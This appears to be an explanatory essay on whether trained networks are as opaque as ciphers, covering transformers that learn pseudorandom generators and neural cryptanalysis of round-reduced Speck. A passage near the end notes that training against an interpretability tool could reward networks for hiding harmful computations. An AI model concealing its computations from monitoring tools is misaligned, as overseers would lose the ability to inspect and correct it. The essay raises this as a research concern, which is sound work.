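A function that is simple in the sense of having a short program can still be hard for a network to learn, even if it is nothing like a secure cipher. Suppose a function computes the parity of 50 digits chosen from 100, and we don't know which 50. The program is short, and we can find the 50 digits by solving linear equations with little more than 100 examples, but gradient descent usually fails to learn the function.

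Information in a network need not be hidden just because it has no short description. A telephone directory is hard to compress because no rule gives people's numbers, but anyone can look up a number or correct a mistake in it. AES output, by contrast, has a short description but looks meaningless without the key. The facts a network has memorised are incompressible, like the directory. Finding where the network stores them may be difficult, but this is a different problem from breaking a cipher.

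### Networks that learned to predict pseudorandom numbers

Many programs use pseudorandom number generators that pass common statistical tests but are not secure. These are useful intermediate cases because their output looks random, but a network can learn to predict some of them.

A *linear congruential generator* multiplies the last number by a, adds c and keeps the remainder after dividing by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it gives

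1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

and then repeats. The sequence looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate. The last two binary digits repeat every four steps and the last three every eight. For example, the first number is 0001 in binary and the ninth is 1001, so they differ only in the first digit.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on such sequences. With m fixed at 2,048, a one-layer transformer learned to continue sequences with values of a and c that it had not seen in training. Although it received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its binary digits, its internal representation separated odd numbers from even ones and grouped numbers by their remainders after division by 4, 8 and so on.

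To predict each number, the network looks back by the largest power of two that fits within the sequence so far. If it looks back eight steps, for example, it can copy the last three binary digits. As expected, its accuracy jumped each time the sequence length reached a power of two. When the researchers blocked all of its attention except to the most important earlier number, it could still copy the last digits but could no longer predict the others.

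They also trained larger networks that had to work out m for themselves. Some parts of one network's attention specialised in remainders for particular prime numbers. When they removed the part that dealt with 7, the network could no longer predict the digits that depended on 7, but it still did better than chance on those that depended on 2 and 3.

Another part attended to the largest numbers so far, which give an estimate of m. In a sequence where m was 2,048, Tao and colleagues replaced this part's output with its output from a sequence where m was 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024, as if that were m. The researchers still couldn't say exactly how this network calculated the higher digits.

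In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) studied a harder family, permuted congruential generators. These mix the digits of a hidden state and output only part of the result. When m was 2¹⁶, networks trained on one type of generator predicted new sequences almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs. In a related test without the mixing, a network that saw only one binary digit of each state predicted the next digit with 95% accuracy after 256 outputs.

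The networks needed about ½√m outputs to reach 90% accuracy. NumPy, a popular Python library, uses a generator of this kind with m = 2¹²⁸. If that trend continued, a network would need about nine billion billion outputs to predict it. An earlier attack designed by people needs only 64 outputs, but it assumes that the attacker knows a and m. It can also take 20,000 hours of processor time.

Training was difficult well before that point. For values of m from 2²⁰ upwards, networks failed to learn in the time available unless they had first been trained on smaller values. Tao and Barkeshli found that their networks grouped numbers whose binary digits had the same pattern of zeros after rotation, which fits a rotation that the generator performs. But they can't fully explain how the trained networks make their predictions.

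In other cases there is nothing new to explain, because the network has learned a formula that people already know. The Mersenne Twister, another common generator, computes each new state from three earlier ones. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) examined the weights of a network trained to predict this generator and concluded that the network had learned the generator's formula.

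### A network that attacked a cipher

Encrypted data should look random, and a network trained on random data will find no pattern, as TII's *Researchers extend the use of deep learning for distinguishing encrypted text* points out. But a weakened cipher may leave some pattern to find. Gohr (2019), in *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 using Deep Learning*, trained networks on shortened versions of Speck, a cipher the US National Security Agency published in 2013.

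This version of Speck encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds. Each round treats the data as two 16-bit halves:

```
new left  = ((left, rotated 7 places) + right) XOR key
new right = (right, rotated 2 places) XOR new left
```

Gohr encrypted pairs of messages that differed in one particular bit, using only a few rounds. He then trained a network to distinguish the resulting pairs from pairs that came from unrelated messages. Cryptographers usually do this by recording the difference between the two encrypted messages and looking up its probability in a table. Gohr's network was more accurate:

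| Rounds | Table of differences | Gohr's network | Later method without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 60.3% |

He also used his networks to find keys for 11 rounds of Speck with about 2³⁸ operations, compared with 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier attack. But he couldn't explain what the network had found that the table had missed.

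In *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, Benamira, Gerault and colleagues took pairs that the five-round network had confidently recognised and decrypted them by one or two rounds. After two rounds of decryption, the differences in 12 of the 32 bits usually followed a fixed pattern. The network recognised more than 99% of the pairs with this pattern.

They used this to design the method in the last column of the table. It tries all 4,096 possible values of the relevant key bits, uses each to undo one round, and looks up how likely the resulting differences are. At five rounds, it classified 97.6% of pairs the same way as Gohr's network.

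Bao, Lu and colleagues explained the remaining advantage more exactly in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis*. XORing the two encrypted halves cancels the key and leaves the right half from before the last round, rotated by two places. Anyone can therefore work out one of the two numbers that the last round added together, even without the key.

The number being added affects which differences are likely. In binary, 4 + 2 and 5 + 2 give 110 and 111, which differ in one digit, but 4 + 3 and 5 + 3 give 0111 and 1000, which differ in all four. A table of differences averages over such cases, but someone who knows the number being added can tell which case applies.

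Bao and colleagues added rules based on this idea to the table, which generally made it more accurate. Adding the same rules to the network's outputs didn't help, probably because the network was already using the information. A slower method that used the known number more fully was more accurate than the network.

These studies give strong evidence about which information the network uses, but weaker evidence about how its roughly 100,000 weights process it, because two methods can produce the same answers in different ways. Still, cryptographers turned what a network had learned into rules they could understand and improve. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) describes a similar success with another cipher, SKINNY. By changing a network's inputs, the researchers found that it seemed to rely on only 8 bits, then found explicit rules that work for any key.

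The pattern in Speck also fades quickly as the number of rounds grows. Gohr's network was right only 51.4% of the time at eight rounds, and the full cipher has 22.

### Access and success

An attacker usually knows how a cipher works but not its key, whereas researchers who have a network's weights can see and change everything inside it. That access alone isn't enough to explain a system. If we stop SHA-256 halfway and change one bit, about half of the output bits change, in no pattern that anyone can use. Changing part of a network is often more informative. When Tao and colleagues removed the part that dealt with 7, they mainly damaged the digits that depended on it.

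The comparison could become more accurate if engineers trained networks to avoid triggering an interpretability tool. This training might make the networks behave better, but it could also favour harmful computations that the tool doesn't recognise, and so unintentionally reward hiding.

Cryptographers and interpretability researchers also have different standards of success. A cipher's designers must remove every pattern that an attacker could use, even a slight one, whereas researchers who study a network can learn something useful from a single pattern. But a guarantee that the network will never do something dangerous has to account for every exception to the patterns they find.

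| | Secure cipher or hash function | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | People design it to leave no usable pattern | Gradient descent adjusts it to fit patterns in data |
| Access | The procedure is public, but a cipher's key is secret | Researchers with the weights can read and change every number |
| Learnability | No efficient method can learn to predict it from examples without the key | Training has already found some pattern if the network does better than chance on new inputs |
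| Standard of success | One small detectable pattern is a flaw | A partial explanation can be useful, but a guarantee must cover every case |
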